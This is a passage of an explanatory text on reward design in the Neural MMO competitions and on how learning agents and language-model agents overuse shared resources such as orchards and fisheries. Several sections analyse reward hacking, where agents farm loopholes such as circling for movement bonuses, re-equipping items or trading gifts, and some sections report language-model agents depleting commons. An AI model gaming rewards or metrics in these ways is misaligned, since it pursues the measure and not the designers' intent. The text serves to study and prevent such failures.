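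Version 2.0 no longer requires a single objective for all agents. At the start of an episode, the game gives each agent a task, such as reaching a place, raising a skill or making a profit. The policy receives a description of the task along with its other observations, so the same policy can act differently when the task changes. Researchers call this task-conditional learning.

Each task is a short piece of code that returns a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete. The organisers fed this code to a language model, which turned it into a list of numbers used as input to the policy. Similar tasks produce similar lists, which may help the policy with tasks it wasn't trained on. The policy can choose actions without the language model, so it can remain small.

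Values between 0 and 1 let the designer reward partial progress. In an example by Suárez and colleagues, an agent has to defeat ten players. Each kill adds 0.06, with a bonus of 0.1 for the first kill and 0.3 for the third.

| Players defeated | Progress |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1 |

The number of kills can't fall, so an agent can't be rewarded twice for the same progress. But another example task measures a character's current distance from its starting point, which falls when the character turns back. If a designer rewarded only the increases, the agent could keep earning reward by walking back and forth, like the simulated bicycle that rode in circles.

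The NeurIPS 2023 competition tested this approach with 1,297 training tasks and 63 evaluation tasks. Choe, Suárez and colleagues (2025) report in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* that only 2.1 percent of the tasks overlapped exactly. The overlap was 22.3 percent when they counted only the type of condition, ignoring details such as item or level. Contestants could change the reward, the learning algorithm and the network, but had only eight hours of training on a high-end processor.

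The organisers first let each policy control all 128 agents. They then put the nine best policies into the same games, where each controlled 14 agents. These are the shares of evaluation tasks that the leading submissions completed:

| Submission | Against copies of itself | Against other submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Takeru (joint winner) | 17.1% | 25.2% |
| Yao Feng (joint winner) | 16.6% | 24.9% |
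| Saidinesh | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| Mori | 8.8% | 10.6% |
| Jimyhzhu | 8.1% | 10.1% |
| Organisers' baseline | 6.0% | 6.4% |

The best submission completed about four times as many tasks as the baseline, but still failed three out of four. It scored lower against 127 copies of itself than in games shared with other submissions, because most of its rivals in the shared games were weaker and interfered less. A completion rate therefore depends on the opponents, even though the tasks are fixed.

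Many of the difficult tasks also required steps that the agents rarely completed. Choe and colleagues note that agents did poorly at equipping medium-level items during training. Training directly on high-level items wouldn't have helped, because the agents couldn't meet the prerequisites. The task reward favoured better equipment, but the agents seldom reached it, so this was mainly a problem of exploration. The organisers therefore gave agents easy tasks, such as eating and drinking, more often during training.

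The organisers had also planned a contest in curriculum design, meaning the choice and order of training tasks, but dropped it after losing most of their promised computing support. *Syllabus* (2024) later connected Neural MMO 2.0 to methods that choose training tasks automatically. Most such methods assume a single agent, so the researchers updated the curriculum with results from all 128 agents.

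### Are many tasks harder to exploit?

Having many tasks makes any one trick less valuable. An agent that found a loophole in one of the 63 evaluation tasks would raise its completion rate by at most 1.6 percentage points. It also can't rely on one routine, because a routine that earns gold won't help when the task is to cross the map. Contestants trained on a different set of tasks, so they had less opportunity to fit a policy to the exact conditions of the test.

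But tasks can share requirements. Across 86 submissions, Choe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between a policy's rank by average lifespan and its rank by tasks completed, so ranking by survival would have produced nearly the same order as ranking by the 63 evaluation tasks. Only one task explicitly required an agent to survive for all 1,024 steps, but the others also take time, and a dead character can't complete them.

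The correlation doesn't show that the organisers could have kept the survival objective, because it compares policies that contestants had trained to complete tasks. If they had trained only for lifespan, a policy that hid and ate might have ranked higher on lifespan but lower on tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute reward hacking to this kind of breakdown in correlation. The 2022 competition had already shown that teams could survive well without using much of the game.

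The choice of tasks also favours some kinds of play over others. Choe, Sullivan and Suárez (2024), in *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents*, list all 63:

| Category | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 44 | Equip a level-3 bow |
| Skills | 8 | Reach level 10 in fishing |
| Market | 5 | Make a profit of 100 gold |
| Combat | 3 | Defeat 20 players |
| Exploration | 2 | Reach a particular tile |
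| Survival | 1 | Stay alive for 1,024 steps |

Items account for 70 percent of the tasks, and an agent that mastered only the market would complete at most 8 percent. The paper also offers a score that gives each category equal weight, so one survival task counts as much as all 44 item tasks together. Both scoring methods make some skills count more than others, and an MMO designer would have to make a similar choice.

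Each task can also encourage short-sighted play by itself. An agent that has to hoard 100 gold gains nothing directly from buying armour, and the task gives it no reason to care what happens after it succeeds. MMO players have to decide which goals are worth pursuing and when to change them, whereas task-conditional agents have those decisions made for them.

The competition's agents were too weak to show how well the system resists exploitation. Pan and colleagues' agents often discovered harmful strategies only after they became more capable, and Neural MMO's best entrant failed most of its tasks. A varied set of tasks probably limits the damage from a single bad reward, but it offers less protection against a habit that helps with almost every task, such as avoiding risk.

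### Minigames and larger training runs

Meta MMO, which Choe, Sullivan and Suárez released in 2024, turns Neural MMO into several smaller games. In one, a team loses when its leader dies, and in another, a team has to hold the centre of the map. Designers can switch off systems such as foraging or trade and make a game harder as agents improve.

Changing the rules altered the agents' behaviour even when the policy stayed the same. Teammates spread out when foraging was switched on, because food takes time to regrow, but moved in tight groups to fight when it was off. A designer who wants players to explore may therefore have more success changing where food grows than adding a reward for exploration.

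Choe and colleagues also compared policies trained on one game with "generalist" policies trained on several. After the same amount of practice at a particular game, the generalists played it about as well or better. This suggests that training on several games need not reduce performance much. But in the 63-task test, even the best version completed fewer than 16 percent of the tasks. Its opponents were other versions from the same experiment, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 2023 scores.

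The survival game in Meta MMO rewards agents for each step they stay alive, which seems different from penalising death. With a reward of 1 per step and death after T steps, the return is

1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

The return from the old penalty is −γᵀ. Adding 1 to it and dividing by 1 − γ gives the new return, so both rewards rank policies the same way, apart from a negligible difference when an agent survives all 1,024 steps. The increase in γ from 0.95 in version 1.3 to 0.99 matters more. A death 100 steps away now has a weight of 0.37 instead of 0.006.

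Even a γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of only one minute. If a full set of equipment takes three minutes to acquire, the reward for completing it is discounted at the start to only 5 percent of its full value. The task system made the goal more flexible, but agents still needed help reaching it, so the baseline adds shaped rewards for health, experience, attack, defence and gold to the task reward.

The organisers have since closed their evaluation servers, and Neural MMO's documentation directs researchers to test their agents locally. Development has focused on speed. *Massively Multiagent Minigames* reports that the 2023 baseline trained at 779 steps per second. *PufferLib 3.0*, PufferAI's announcement of new training software, lists speeds of 500,000 to 1 million steps per second for games such as Neural MMO.

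Neural MMO 3, a new version written in C, supports hundreds to thousands of agents and keeps the game's foraging, combat, equipment and trade. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) reports a training run of 640 billion steps, which took 80 hours on six graphics cards. That is about 12,000 years of play and 64,000 times as many steps as the original 2023 baseline. The paper does not report the share of tasks that the agents completed. That much experience should help agents discover by chance the steps that lead to better equipment. At a γ of 0.99, though, they would still have little incentive to spend several minutes acquiring it unless they earned rewards along the way.

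## Neural MMO: what contestants rewarded

In the 2023 Neural MMO competition, contestants had eight hours to train one policy on 1,297 tasks. Choe and colleagues retrained the top five submissions for the same eight hours, and each run covered 15 to 22 million steps. A game with 128 agents produces at most 131,072 steps, so each run equaled roughly 115 to 170 games in which nobody died. That gives each task about 11 to 17 agent lives lasting a full game. Agents with so little practice rarely discover by chance how to obtain good equipment, so most of the five teams added shaped rewards. They describe their choices in short reports that Choe and colleagues published with the results.

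The teams built on the organisers' starter kit, which rewards progress on the task and adds three bonuses. AIcrowd's *Preparing the pkl submission file for a custom policy*, a notebook from the competition's website, shows the default weights of the bonuses: 0.03 for restoring health, 0.02 for moving in varied directions and 0.01 for causing varied game events, such as inflicting damage or selling an item.

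### Fewer bonuses, better results

Jianming Gao and Yunkun Li, who were joint winners as Takeru, tested all three bonuses. Their agents did significantly better without the health and movement bonuses, while the event bonus noticeably helped with many kinds of task. They kept only the event bonus and the standard task reward. Their report gives no figures for these comparisons and doesn't explain why the health and movement bonuses hurt performance.

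An agent can only restore health after losing it, so a bonus for healing without a matching charge for injury has the same fault as the healing reward in Pokémon Red. The movement bonus has a different problem. Saidinesh Pola, another contestant, used a version based on the entropy of the agent's recent moves, a measure of how varied they are:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of recent moves in each direction. An agent that walks straight towards a distant tile has an entropy of 0. One that steps north, east, south and west in turn has an entropy of 2, the maximum for four directions, and ends up where it started. The bonus may get an untrained agent moving, but later it favours circling over travelling. Two of the 63 evaluation tasks required agents to reach a particular tile or get 64 tiles away from their starting point.

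The event bonus is harder to farm. The starter kit counts the different events each agent has caused, and the bonus appears to depend on that count, in which case an agent gains nothing by repeating an event. Gao and Li thought the bonus made progress on hard tasks easier by teaching general skills, especially the use of gold. For example, an agent that sells its first item gets a small reward long before it can afford armour.

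They also tried extra rewards for attacking and harvesting on tasks that required those actions, and a penalty for damaging other players, in the hope that agents would live longer. Neither significantly improved the results.

### Games that ended too early

Gao and Li found another fault in a setting outside the reward function. The starter kit stopped a training game as soon as fewer than eight agents were alive. This saved time, because about nine in ten agents are often dead by the last quarter of a game, and simulating the world for a few survivors produces little training experience. But it also removed the rewards that hard tasks depend on.

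Suppose an agent's task is to equip a level-3 bow. It would need 200 steps to forage and another 500 to fight and save gold, and could equip the bow at step 800. At step 600, another agent starves, which leaves seven alive, and the game resets. The agent's preparations have earned it almost nothing, so training does little to make them more likely. An agent whose task is to eat or drink gets its full reward within the first few dozen steps, so the early reset doesn't affect it. Over many games that end this early, the policy improves at easy tasks and learns little about hard ones.

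A higher discount factor would not have helped, because it only changes the weight of later rewards, and there were none after the reset. Some training programs add an estimate of what the agent would have earned if the game had continued, but an agent that has never experienced the late game has no good basis for that estimate.

The smith's apprentice had the same problem because the designer had fixed the episode length too short. In Neural MMO, the length depended on how quickly other agents died. Games would have been shortest at the start of training, when agents were worst at surviving, so agents had the least chance to see late rewards while they still knew little about the game.

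Gao and Li lowered the threshold from eight to zero, so a game could continue as long as anyone was alive, up to its normal limit of 1,024 steps. This produces less experience per hour, but they also switched to a faster way of running several games in parallel.

The starter kit also tried to keep agents alive into the late game by making 20 percent of them resistant to hunger and thirst during training. Gao and Li found that this increased the risk of death in the evaluation, where no agent had that protection. An agent that has learned that hunger does little damage may wait too long to look for food. The other joint winner, Yao Feng, also switched the resistance off. Feng also varied the period at the start of a game in which nobody could attack a new character, so that agents wouldn't rely on it.

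Gao and Li say that longer games helped with hard tasks, but they don't report a separate result for that change, so the size of its effect is unknown. They also trained on 1,280 maps instead of 128, halved the final number of computer-controlled characters and rescaled the network's inputs.

### Yao Feng's five rewards

Feng dropped the starter kit's three bonuses, kept the task reward, and added five others. The last column of the table is based on an analysis of the descriptions because Feng doesn't report any farming.

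| Reward | What it measures | What it was meant to prevent | Could an agent farm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Change in health | Letting health run down | Hardly, because losses cancel gains |
| Experience | Highest experience in any skill | Practising too many skills at once | Yes, by practising whichever skill is easiest |
| Defence | Average defence against the three attack styles | Going without armour | Only if gains count and losses don't |
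| Attack | Increase in total damage inflicted | Avoiding fights | Yes, by hitting weak opponents |
| Gold | Change in gold | Buying useless items | Not by spending and regaining it, but hoarding is rewarded |

The attack reward is the easiest to farm because total damage never falls. An agent can keep earning it by fighting weak opponents for as long as it can find them. The defence reward could have had a similar loophole. In Neural MMO, the same action puts equipment on and takes it off, so an agent rewarded only for increases in defence could earn reward repeatedly by taking the same hat off and putting it back on.

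The gold reward also makes useful purchases less attractive. If each unit of gold is worth 0.01 points, a piece of armour that costs 20 gold immediately loses the agent 0.2 points. Buying it is worthwhile only if the extra defence and better prospects on the task are worth more than that. The reward helps an agent whose task is to hoard 100 gold, but works against one whose task is to buy 20 items. Feng's report doesn't give the weights, so we can't tell how strong these effects were.

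Feng dealt with some problems by removing actions instead of adding penalties. Agents could not give away items or gold, because Feng considered doing so a poor choice in most cases. They also could not attack neutral computer-controlled characters, because those attacks often got the agents killed. The attack reward may have encouraged those fights, but Feng doesn't discuss this.

### Opposite choices, nearly equal scores

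Gao and Li found the event bonus helpful, while Feng found it "not very useful". Yet their submissions finished only 0.33 percentage points apart in the final games.

The gap is too small to rank the two policies. Each policy faced every evaluation task about 400 times in those games, for a total of about 25,200 trials per policy. If the trials are treated as independent, the sampling error for the difference is roughly 0.4 points at most, which is larger than the gap. The organisers declared a tie after further evaluation.

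The two findings about the event bonus don't have to conflict. Feng's agents already earned reward for damage, experience and gold, which many of the same events produce, so the bonus may have added little. Feng's network also had a memory, which Takeru's lacked, and agents with different networks may need different rewards. Or one team may have had a lucky or unlucky training run, since neither team reports how many times it repeated the comparison. More evaluation games can't settle this, because they measure one trained policy more precisely but don't show how well the same reward would work in another training run.

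Two lower-ranked submissions each beat the organisers' baseline by about four percentage points, one with a new reward and one without. Kun Zhang, who competed as Mori, changed the reward and training settings but kept the starter kit's network. Yonghui Zhu, who competed as Jimyhzhu, changed the network and training settings but kept the standard reward.

Gao and Li noticed that the baseline's policy sometimes lost all randomness early in training. An agent with such a policy always takes the same action in a given situation and stops exploring, so it can look short-sighted even if its reward and horizon are well chosen. They suspected that some item values were far larger than the network's other inputs. Scaling the inputs to between 0 and 1, along with a few other changes to the network's inputs and actions, produced a significantly better agent under the same training settings.

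### Gifts worth more than kills

Pola wanted agents to fight, trade, gather and explore, and added a small bonus for each:

| Action | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Killing an enemy | 0.00056 |
| Gaining a combat or fishing level, up to level 5 | 0.01 |
| Gaining a combat or fishing level above 5 | 0.02 |
| Harvesting an item | 0.01 |
| Giving an item or gold to another player | 0.03 |
| Moving in varied directions | Depends on the entropy of recent moves |

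The larger bonus for higher levels encourages agents to keep improving when levels take longer to gain. The reward for gifts is harder to justify. One gift earns as much as about 54 kills, and two agents could pass the same coin back and forth for 0.03 points each time. Since the same policy controls many agents in training, both partners could learn the habit.

Pola had noticed that agents failed to use gold in the market, and apparently meant the bonus to encourage trade. But the bonus rewarded giving gold away, which isn't trade, and none of the 63 evaluation tasks required a gift. Pola doesn't say whether agents exploited the bonus. The submission finished third, and the two winning teams removed the loophole by disabling gifts.

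### A reward for dying

Zhang's first set of rewards, partly borrowed from the 2022 winner realikun, included 3 points for completing a task, 0.005 per point of health gained or lost, and 0.02 whenever food and water restored health. Zhang also meant to penalize dying, but a coding error gave the agent 0.02 points when it died.

The error probably did little harm. If the health reward counted the fatal blow, an agent that lost its last 10 points of health also lost 0.05 points of reward, so dying still lowered its total by 0.03 points. It also could no longer earn the 3 points for completing its task. If Zhang had made the same mistake with a penalty of 3, an agent could have earned as much by starving in the first few seconds as by completing its task.

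The reward for restoring health had a flaw even without a coding error. Suppose a character loses 50 health in a fight and recovers it over five steps. The changes in health cancel out, but the recovery earns 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 points. At that rate, 150 recovery steps earn as much as completing a task, so an agent with a hard task could do well over time by repeatedly getting hurt and recovering.

Zhang's more serious mistake was to spend most of the competition trying to increase a measure called TotalScore, before discovering that the organisers ranked contestants by the number of completed tasks. The report doesn't define TotalScore, but if TotalScore included partial progress, the two measures could rank agents differently. An agent that got 80 percent of the way through each of five tasks would score 4 without completing any. One that finished a single task and got 20 percent of the way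 through each of the other four would score only 1.8, but would rank higher in the competition.

A second set of rewards, which relied more on punishment, raised TotalScore by about 10 percent when Zhang tuned it with an automatic search. These rewards came too late to affect the submission, and the improvement may not have led to more completed tasks. Zhang found no benefit from penalising agents that ran out of food or water. The health reward may have made that penalty redundant, since hunger and thirst already reduce health.

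Zhang's results also depended on the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a training run. When the organisers retrained the top five submissions, four matched their original ranks, but Zhang's didn't quite reproduce its original result. The organisers attributed the discrepancy to instability between seeds and found no manipulation. Zhang suggests searching automatically for favourable seeds, but acknowledges that this wouldn't improve the method itself.

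Such a search can make a useless reward look good. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if all ten use the same reward. A designer who tries ten seeds with a new bonus and only one without it could easily credit the bonus with that difference.

### LastOrder's denser reward

The winners of the IJCAI 2022 competition had an easier reward problem because the achievement score gave points for early progress. Chen and colleagues used that score directly as the reward for their strongest built-in opponent, and six teams convincingly beat that opponent.

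The winning team, LastOrder, came from the Chinese video company Bilibili. According to Bilibili Tech's *Reinforcement Learning in Neural MMO*, the game's sparse rewards were enough for baseline performance. The team then built a denser reward from other information in the game to teach the strategies it wanted. The article doesn't list the reward's terms or weights, so other designers can't copy it or check it for loopholes.

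LastOrder also trained its agents partly against earlier versions of themselves. Agents trained only against the latest version can come to rely on its particular weaknesses, and in the competition LastOrder's agents had to face 15 unfamiliar teams. Bilibili Tech's *Neural MMO Massive AI Team Survival Challenge* reports that agents from both LastOrder and the runner-up, NeuralNoob, began to cooperate after the teams adjusted their rewards and networks. Because both teams changed their rewards and networks together, the cooperation can't be credited to the rewards alone.

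The 2022 contestants also had much more time to train their agents. The organisers' baseline took two days of training to win half its games and four days to win 80 percent, while the 2023 contestants were limited to eight hours of training.

### Checks for a new reward

The contestants' reports support five checks, most of which cost little compared with a failed training run.

1. Log each reward term separately. A graph of the death term alone would have shown Zhang's error at once, because it would have been positive. In the total reward, 0.02 points disappear beside 3 points for a completed task. It also helps to log what agents do. Choe and colleagues did this in Meta MMO, where they recorded the share of agents that ate, drank, landed hits, killed players or used items. A count of gifts would have shown whether Pola's agents were farming them.

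2. Compare the reward with the score, using the exact measure that will decide the ranking. The comparison should cover each type of task as well as the total. Gao and Li discovered that their agents hardly progressed on hard tasks by grouping the results in this way, and then looked for the causes.

3. Watch replays. An agent that circles or keeps taking its hat off is easy to recognise on screen, even if nobody thought to log that behaviour. In the 2022 competition, the best score rose suddenly three times, after the organisers released the starter kit, the baseline and a replay viewer. Chen and colleagues concluded that these tools were useful or at least motivating.

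4. Repeat the training with several seeds. If scores vary by 1 point between seeds, a comparison of two single runs has a typical error of 1.4 points. With eight runs of each version, the error falls to 0.5, so an improvement of 1 point starts to stand out. That takes 16 runs, or 128 hours at eight hours each.

5. Train without each bonus in turn, and once with the task reward alone. The last run matters because two bonuses may do the same job. Removing either one then makes no difference, and a designer could wrongly conclude that neither is needed.

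Anyone can now test whether the event bonus or the rest of the design explains the near tie between Takeru and Feng. The Neural MMO repository of baseline agents includes both agents and keeps the network and the reward in separate parts of the code, so a researcher could, with some adaptation, train each network with each reward. Training eight seeds for each of the four combinations would take 256 hours, or about 11 days on one machine.

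## Shared resources: agents that harvest until nothing regrows

The Neural MMO contestants improved their agents by changing rewards and letting games run longer. But a longer game gives an agent no reason to wait if another player will take whatever it leaves behind. Economists use the term "common-pool resource" for anything that many people can use up, such as a fishery or a pasture, and they call its ruin through overuse the tragedy of the commons. MMOs have many such resources, including herbs, ore and the wild animals that players hunt.

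### When waiting pays

Suppose a plant is worth 1 now and grows by 10 percent for each step that nobody picks it. N agents are standing next to it. If one of them waits, each of the N agents is equally likely to pick the plant on the next step. Picking it now is worth 1, and waiting is worth

γ × 1.1 / N

| Agents (N) | Value of waiting at γ = 0.99 | Value of waiting at γ = 1 | Growth per step that would justify waiting at γ = 0.99 |
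|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.10 | about 1% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.55 | about 102% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | about 405% |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.09 | about 1,112% |

An agent alone with the plant should wait. With one rival, waiting is worth about half as much as picking immediately. Raising the discount factor γ to 1 hardly helps, because waiting loses value mainly through the risk that the rival picks the plant first.

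Protecting the plant would help. At a γ of 0.99, an agent should wait if it has at least a 92 percent chance of picking the plant itself later. Splitting every gain equally among the N agents also works, because picking now earns each agent 1/N and waiting earns each 1.09/N, so waiting is better for any number of agents. OpenAI Five's heroes shared their rewards this way at full team spirit.

The calculation assumes that the rivals won't wait, but if they might, patience matters again. Suppose two agents share a herd worth 10 that grows by 10 percent a step, and either could take all of it at once. If both take only the growth, each earns 0.5 per step, a return of about 50 at a γ of 0.99. Taking the whole herd earns 10 and nothing afterwards, so an agent should hold back as long as its rival does. If it expects the rival to take the herd, it should try to take it first. At a γ of 0.9, holding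 back is worth only about 5, so the agent should take the herd even if its rival holds back. Selfish agents therefore preserve the herd only if they have a long horizon and expect restraint from each other. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of language-model agents, also examines how selfish use of a shared resource changes with the weight given to later benefits.

### Twelve agents in an orchard

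Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), most of them at DeepMind, tested what learning agents do with a shared resource in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Twelve agents collect apples on a grid. An apple grows back only if other apples remain within two squares of its spot, and it grows back faster if there are more of them:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
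|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Agents that pick every apple in a patch end all growth there until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Each agent learns separately and is rewarded only for the apples it collects. The discount factor is 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps.

That horizon is long enough to justify restraint. Suppose one apple is left among six empty spots. An agent that eats it gets a reward of 1. If the agent leaves that apple and eats each new one that appears, it gets an apple about every 17 steps, for a return of about 5.8. When Perolat and colleagues put a single agent on a small map, it learned a nearly optimal way to harvest without exhausting the apples. A designer can use the same test in an MMO. If an agent preserves a resource when alone but depletes it around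 other players, their presence is the likely cause.

Agents can also "tag" each other with a beam, which removes the target from the game for 25 steps. Tagging doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the target can't collect apples while it's out, and the attacker loses a little time aiming.

An individual agent's reward says little about how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures:

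| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Apples that all agents together collect per step | 2 if the group collects 2,000 apples in 1,000 steps |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality | 1 if all agents collect the same amount, 1/12 if one of twelve gets everything |
| Sustainability | Average step at which agents collect their apples | About 500 for a steady harvest, about 250 if the apples run out halfway |
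| Peace | Average number of agents not in time-out | 12 if nobody tags anyone |

If Rᵢ is the number of apples that agent i collects and N is the number of agents, equality is

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Training went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered and picked apples as they came across them. Tagging brought them no benefit yet, and they soon stopped doing it. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its peak.

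Then the agents became good at finding dense patches, and they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the lowest point in training, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start, when they moved at random.

From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually slightly exceeded their original levels, but peace declined. The agents had learned to tag rivals to stop them from taking scarce apples, and they gradually began to do so even when apples were plentiful. The recovery came largely from this tagging, which always kept some agents in time-out and let the rest harvest freely without exhausting the orchard. When the researchers disabled tagging, agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended. A designer who looked only at the number of apples would not have noticed that the agents were fighting more.

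### Private territory

Perolat and colleagues then let only one of the twelve agents tag. It took over a small territory, drove the others out and harvested there without exhausting the apples. It earned more than the other eleven, which stripped the rest of the map. The tagger was just as selfish, but because it kept the others out, it could later collect what it left to grow.

In another experiment, all twelve agents could tag, and the researchers varied the walls. When each region had a single entrance, agents could defend it more easily, and inequality rose. The first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally fertile, but never did if one region was richer. On maps with several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no advantage.

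Tagging also left the group worse off than it could have been. Late in training, an agent earned more by tagging whatever the others did, so the stable outcome was for everyone to tag. But the average return would have been highest if seven agents hadn't tagged.

An MMO could give each player a private farm plot, so players wouldn't have to fight to protect a growing crop. The designer would still have to decide who gets the best land.

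### A recovery that depends on the algorithm

Agents don't always get past the second phase. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with two learning algorithms. With DQN, the algorithm that Perolat and colleagues used, the agents again ruined the orchard and then recovered. With PPO, which OpenAI Five used, they kept overharvesting no matter how long they trained, and changing the training settings didn't help.

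The difference may come from the data each algorithm learns from. DQN stores and reuses old experience, while PPO learns only from recent play. Once every agent is greedy, recent play contains no examples of a healthy orchard. Caftory and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it separately.

To test a remedy, they compared pairs of whole episodes by a measure of group success, such as efficiency, and trained a neural network to predict rewards for individual actions that would add up to more in the better episode. The agents then learned from those predicted rewards. In one version, the network learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with four neighbours. PPO agents trained this way stopped destroying the orchard.

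The designer still has to choose the measure. In a second version of the method, agents trained for efficiency alone became steadily less equal. When the researchers instead trained agents on efficiency multiplied by equality, both stayed high. They tested the method only in this game, and with comparisons that were always correct, whereas human judges would make mistakes.

### Rewards for envy and guilt

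Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, changed the reward to make agents dislike inequality. They borrowed the idea from a model of human behaviour in economics. On each step, an agent receives

u = r − α/(N−1) × Σ max(eⱼ − e, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(e − eⱼ, 0)

Here r is the agent's ordinary reward, e is its recent reward, and eⱼ is the recent reward of another agent j. Recent reward is a running total in which older rewards gradually count for less. The researchers needed it because agents rarely eat apples on the same step, so comparing their rewards on a single step would mean little.

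The α term penalises an agent for having less than others, which resembles envy, and the β term penalises it for having more, which resembles guilt. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values, an agent whose recent reward is 2 points below everyone else's loses 10 points per step, while one that is 2 points ahead loses only 0.1.

Hughes and colleagues tested envy and guilt separately in Harvest, an apple-gathering game for five agents. Apples regrow much as in the earlier orchard, but agents can fine each other instead of tagging. A fine takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target. One envious agent among the five was enough to keep the apples regrowing, because it fined agents that overharvested. Guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it.

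Guilt worked better in a second game, Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody removes waste from a river. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent earns more by picking apples while another cleans. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned the river. Envy didn't help, because fining a lazy agent doesn't remove any waste.

Both penalties arrive long before the damage from overharvesting appears. An envious agent loses reward as soon as a rival pulls ahead, and it can fine the rival immediately. When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. So the extra reward also eased a credit assignment problem, since agents no longer had to connect an apple eaten now with an empty orchard much later.

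With this method, the group in Harvest lost a large part of its reward to fines, each of which destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples. Guilty agents are also easy to exploit, so guilt works only if most agents have it. In an MMO, envy would penalize a new character on nearly every step, because it has less than almost everyone around it, and the best way to reduce the penalty might be to harm richer players.

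Agents also have to see each other's rewards, a requirement that *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tries to remove. In the paper's apple game, one inequity-averse version collapsed into beam fights when the researchers doubled the length of training.

Hughes and colleagues consider sharing all rewards equally ineffective, although it seems simpler. An agent that receives a share of everyone's apples can learn to do nothing. The credit assignment problem that OpenAI Five's heroes had under full team spirit also gets worse as the group grows.

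### Language models that share a lake

Agents that can talk to each other can also agree on a limit. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cooperate or Collapse* with a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all run by the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if less than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months.

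Five agents can safely catch 10 tons each per month, or 120 tons each over the year. If everyone takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and they get nothing more. But a ton of fish left in the lake grows to only 2 tons by the next month, and if each agent is equally likely to catch those fish, the one that left them can expect to get 0.4 tons. Holding back is therefore not worthwhile for an agent unless the others also do it.

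These agents act on written instructions rather than learning from a reward during the game. The researchers worded the instructions to favour neither greed nor cooperation. A collapse can therefore come from poor reasoning as well as from the incentive.

Piatti and colleagues ran the fishery and two equivalent scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best but lasted all 12 months in only 53 percent of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 percent and GPT-4-turbo in 40 percent. Most of the smaller models never lasted the year and usually ruined the resource in the first month or two.

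Much of this overharvesting seems to happen because agents fail to work out the consequences. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch without discussion, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time. Models that did better on this test also made the resource last longer. Agents using the four best-performing models overused the resource by 22 percent more without discussions than with them.

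Runs also lasted four months longer on average when the researchers told agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. They describe this as moral reasoning of the form "What if everybody does that?" But the reminder also gave agents the sustainable limit, so some of the improvement may have come from not having to calculate it.

A single selfish newcomer could disrupt cooperation. When one joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 percent, and the average total catch per agent nearly halved. In some runs, the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

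Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, with three runs for most groups. DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months every time, while GPT-4o-mini ruined the lake in the first month. The researchers then mixed the two:

| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
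| 5 | 0 | All | 12 months |
| 4 | 1 | All | 12 months |
| 3 | 2 | One in three | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 3 | None | 1 month |
| 1 | 4 | None | 1.3 months |
| 0 | 5 | None | 1 month |

The agents fish before their first discussion, so the group has to survive one month without an agreement. If one agent takes 20 tons and the other four take 10 each, 40 tons remain and grow back to 80. The DeepSeek agents could then persuade the greedy one to accept a limit, and catch less themselves while the fish recovered. With more greedy agents, few or no fish were left by the time the group could negotiate.

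### Newer models

Better reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length cooperated less than ordinary language models in a game where players contribute to a common fund. Its explanation is that reasoning led them towards strategies that were sensible for each player but bad for the group.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in a harder version of the apple game. Teams of five agents had to discover which apples were worth most and how quickly they regrew. The agents couldn't talk, but they kept notes between five attempts on the same map. Every team exhausted the orchard in every attempt.

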